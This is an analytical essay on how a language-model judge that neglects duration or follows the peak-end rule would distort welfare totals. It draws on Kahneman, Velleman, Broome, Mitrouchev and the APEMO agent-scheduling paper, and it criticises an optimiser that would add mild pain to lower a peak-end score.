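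Duration neglect can also make a bad outcome look good. An hour of pleasure at +6 followed by ten hours of discomfort at −1 totals −4. If an estimator raises each duration to the power of 0.2, the ten hours count as only 1.6, and the total becomes +4.4. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why some addicts do not regret their addiction, since brief intense pleasure then outweighs long mild misery.

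A user who knew the exponent k could try to correct the scores by raising each one to the power 1/k. If k is 0.2, that means the fifth power, which turns 4.7 back into roughly 2,400. But it also magnifies every other error. A score that is 10 percent too high becomes an estimate 61 percent too high. And if the true exponent is 0.25 and the user corrects for 0.2, the 100 days come out as about 16,800 hours, seven times too many. This correction would be fragile because the exponents for the models that rated money changed with the form of the prompt.

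### The answer depends on how the record is cut

With an exponent of 0.2, ten hours of steady pain judged as one episode score 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If the record divides the same ten hours into ten episodes of one hour, and a program adds their scores, the total is 10. If the record has an entry for every minute, the total is about 265. In general, cutting an episode of length T into n equal parts gives

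n × (T/n)^k = n^(1 − k) × T^k.

When k is 1, n disappears from the formula. For any k below 1, finer cuts raise the total without limit, so even careful record-keeping would not converge on a true score.

People who write records don't divide them into entries with a hedonic calculation in mind. One nurse writes a note every hour of a six-hour shift, and another writes one summary at the end. If every entry got the same score, a program that added the scores would treat the first nurse's patient as having suffered six times as much. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by merging or splitting entries.

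The errors would also give intermittent conditions too much weight relative to continuous ones. Ten separate one-hour headaches would score 10, while a continuous headache of the same intensity lasting 100 days would score 4.7. The two may really differ, for example because of dread before each attack or exhaustion after weeks without rest, but an estimator should base those differences on the ratings of individual moments, not on the number of entries.

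Cutting every record into slices of equal length removes the problem, because each slice of steady pain then gets the same score and the sum grows in proportion to time. The profile-and-sum remedy also removes the problem when the slices differ in length.

### Mild pain added to severe pain

An optimiser is a program that searches for the action with the best score. Suppose one controls a medical procedure that involves ten minutes of pain at 8 and then stops. The peak-end score is 8. If the program adds 20 minutes at 2, the score drops to 5, although the total rises from 80 to 120 pain-minutes. The rule doesn't limit how much time the program can add, because two more hours at 2 would give the same score as 20 more minutes.

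A painless ending would improve the score even more than a mildly painful one and do no harm. The program would therefore add pain only if painless time didn't count as part of the episode, or if it couldn't end the pain without ending the procedure. Both conditions are plausible. In the colonoscopy trial, for example, the milder ending existed only because the instrument stayed in.

An optimiser that gives length a little weight is less extreme but still adds a tail. If it multiplies the peak-end score by T^0.2, where T is the procedure's length, the procedure with the tail scores better than the original until the tail lasts about 95 minutes. The optimiser would choose a much shorter tail, just long enough for the judge to treat it as the ending.

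The same program would assign no value to stopping a steady pain early, and would accept 100 hours of pain at 7 to avoid one minute at 8. It would also cut pleasant episodes short, ending a good evening before it became less enjoyable.

### An agent system built around peaks and endings

In *Alignment in Time*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe a system designed around the peak-end rule to improve remembered quality, though it doesn't estimate welfare. As language models carry out a task over several turns, a scheduler called APEMO decides which turns get extra computing effort. It looks for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting off the subject, and shifts effort from less important turns to repairing bad ones and strengthening the ending. Shi and DiFranzo treat the peak-end rule as a predictable feature of how people judge, not as a bias to correct.

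They define the quality of a session as

Q = w₁ × max(q₁, …, q_T) + w₂ × mean(q_(T−1), q_T),

where q is the quality of a turn and the weights are w₁ and w₂. Two sessions with the same best turn and the same last two turns get the same Q, whether they ran for eight turns or 80. The peak in this formula is the best turn, though the scheduler repairs the worst ones. A repair in the middle of a session therefore leaves Q unchanged unless the repaired turn becomes the best. The full objective also subtracts cumulative frustration and computing cost, so it doesn't ignore bad middle turns altogether.

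In 20 runs of eight turns with two small open models, APEMO's quality score was 14.5 percent higher than that of a simpler peak-end scheduler, and its cost was 6.3 percent higher. When Shi and DiFranzo deliberately damaged the reasoning partway through, APEMO raised the quality of the final result by about 30 percent, but the evidence that it improved recovery just after the damage was mixed. No people took part, so the study can't show whether users remember the sessions more fondly. A higher quality score, as defined above, also doesn't mean that the typical turn improved.

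APEMO repairs bad turns and doesn't add tolerable ones, so it isn't comparable to prolonging the painful procedure. With a fixed budget, though, effort spent on the ending leaves less for the other turns. A user who gets a polished finish after an afternoon of mediocre turns has still had a mediocre afternoon, and a developer who measured only Q would miss that.

### The shape of a life

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) contains the best-known argument against adding up welfare over time. He imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One starts in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other starts in bliss and slides into misery. He thinks most people would call the rising life better. If so, replacement fails, because the value of a good decade depends on what comes before and after it.

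Someone who defends adding up momentary well-being can reply that people secretly assume the joys and miseries of later life are more intense. Velleman doubts this. He says that people asked for a reason would be more likely to answer that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

Velleman also denies that happiness counts for more simply because it comes late. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success, and told nothing else about the life, wouldn't care whether the decade fell in their thirties or their fifties. The politician would prefer the later decade only if it was the culmination of a long climb, or if the earlier one came before a collapse. Even an upward trend isn't enough, because winning an election makes the years of struggle worthwhile, whereas winning the lottery and retiring makes them superfluous, though the politician may be equally well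 off from day to day. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to amounts of momentary well-being can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account.

That is a serious objection to using the integral for whole lives, but it doesn't support the peak-end rule, which is also a formula applied to amounts of momentary well-being. Nor does it support a duration exponent of 0.2. On Velleman's view, years of illness may weigh more or less than their share, depending on what came of them, but they don't weigh less merely because there were many. He also grants that a life with almost no story, spent semi-conscious and inactive from birth to death, would be only as good as the sum of its moments, and ten hours of headache have little more story than such a life.

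It is harder to judge the effect of how the record is divided, because Velleman expects a whole to differ from the sum of its parts. He could accept that ten connected hours of pain are better or worse than ten unconnected ones. But that difference would have to come from how the hours are related in the person's life, which is the same whether the nurse wrote one note or ten.

His view could justify some extra suffering at the end of an episode if that suffering gives the earlier part a point. For example, someone might reasonably put up with painful physiotherapy that makes a hard operation worthwhile. His view would not justify adding twenty minutes of mild pain only to lower the last reading, because the added pain doesn't change the meaning of what came before.

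### Memories that last

Another objection is that, although people misjudge the total, the memory matters more. Kahneman moved towards this view. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman says that people want to be satisfied with the story of their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. Kahneman and Riis estimate that a person lives through about 20,000 moments in a waking day, nearly all of which disappear. In a passage that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman and Robert Sugden compare memory to a photograph album and suggest that the best life might be the one with the best album.

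One version of this view is consistent with the sum, because remembering is itself an experience. Kahneman and colleagues count the slide shows after a safari as part of the outcome. The milder ending of the procedure above adds 40 pain-minutes. If it spares the patient one pain-minute each time the procedure comes to mind, it offsets the added pain after 40 recollections. It could also help by making patients more willing to return for a procedure that protects their health, though the colonoscopy trial left that effect uncertain. Adding a milder ending can therefore be justified under the sum, but only up to a limit, because an ending twice as long needs twice the benefit.

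In the stronger version, the memory replaces the experience. Mitrouchev considers the aim of minimising remembered suffering, which would justify the painful tail, however long, if it improved the memory. But this aim gives no weight to forgotten pain. Kahneman and colleagues describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. The patient never remembers the shock and is indifferent between the toasters each morning. If only memories counted, this indifference would be correct, and an animal's pain at slaughter would count for nothing because the animal does not live to remember it.

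Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a surgeon should tail off a painful procedure so that the patient judges it less bad. He thinks the surgeon should not, as Kahneman also thought at the time. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, whoever has it and whenever it comes, so there should be as little of it as possible. Pleasure seems different to him, because we value it through the person who enjoys it. If listeners would rather a concert stopped after its best piece, we would let it stop. An estimator could then be right to follow the peak-end rule for concerts but not for surgery. Broome doubts that this asymmetry between pleasure and pain can be worked out coherently, and it would be particularly hard to fit into a calculation that subtracts one from the other.

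Other philosophers disagree about the surgeon. In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, Beardman (2000) rejects Broome's explanation and argues that other readings of the cold-water results introduce further values relevant to the choice. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) thinks the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always picked the one with less pain. This makes it hard to treat the preference for the tail as a considered wish. A patient who understood that the tail added pain and still wanted the gentler ending would have a much stronger claim to have that preference respected.

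Even if memories matter, a machine's retrospective evaluation is the wrong thing to consult, because it is only an opinion about a record, and the memory that may last for years is the patient's. A developer who wants to protect that memory should ask the model to predict what the patient will remember and for how long, and enter the prediction as a separate item. A score of 4.7 for 100 days of pain might fairly predict how bad the patient will later say it was, but it doesn't estimate how bad the days were. The way the file divides up the time shouldn't matter under a memory-based standard either, since people don't remember their lives in the units a nurse used.

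### Whether moments can be added at all

The remaining doubts concern the scale. Mitrouchev questions whether the neutral point stays fixed as people adapt. For example, someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may enjoy tuna less than before. He also questions whether two people's ratings of the same pain can be compared, and adding up ratings across everyone affected requires that comparison.

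Mitrouchev's objection to ignoring order is less convincing, because his example changes the ratings as well as the order. John plays football and then has a beer, for ratings of 6 and 7 and a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer gets 5 and the football −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how order can fail to matter, but the sum already reflects the changed ratings. The theory implies only that the same two ratings have the same total in either order. In a real counterexample, John would have equal ratings in both cases and still be better off in one, which is what Velleman claims for whole lives.

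The method for scaling intensities is more troubling. Mitrouchev explains that if an observer judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, the observer can rescale the ratings so that −5 counts twice as much as −3. As with the choices about labour pain, duration neglect could then give intense pain too much weight. A judge who scores pain as intensity × T^0.2 treats one hour at 8 as equal to 32 hours at 4, so rescaling would make pain at 8 count as 32 times as bad as pain at 4.

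Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks what adding well-being could mean. Lengths add because we can lay rods end to end, and the length of the joined rod behaves like a sum. Well-being would need a similar way of joining the things that have it, such as putting stretches of a life one after another. Nebel finds that each way he considers, including that one, involves highly controversial commitments about what is good.

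Velleman goes further about animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time and so can't care about a sequence of moments, and he concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything. This would rule out a single total for farm animals. It also seems to imply that an hour of pain is no worse for the cow than a minute, though Velleman can say that each further minute is bad for the cow while it lasts. Anyone who agrees with Broome that pain is bad wherever it occurs has a reason to count those minutes, even if the cow can't care about them as a sequence.

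If these doubts are right, they count against calculating any total, including a biased one. They give no reason to think that 100 days (2,400 hours) of pain are 4.7 times as bad as an hour, and they don't justify a method whose answer changes when a clerk merges two entries. Uncertainty about the intensity scale doesn't affect the comparison of 2,400 hours with one hour of the same pain, because the value of an hour at that intensity cancels out. The ratio of 2,400 requires only a true zero, a steady scale and the addition condition.

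Someone who rejects addition as well can still deny that a painful tail improves an episode. Kahneman and colleagues derive a weak form of temporal monotonicity from only the assumptions about neutral time and improvement. Adding 20 neutral minutes to the procedure makes it no better or worse. If those minutes are painful instead, the longer episode can't be better than the procedure alone. This follows even if the ratings give only an order and a zero. Choosing between different intensities, such as an hour at 8 and three hours at 4, requires a fuller scale.
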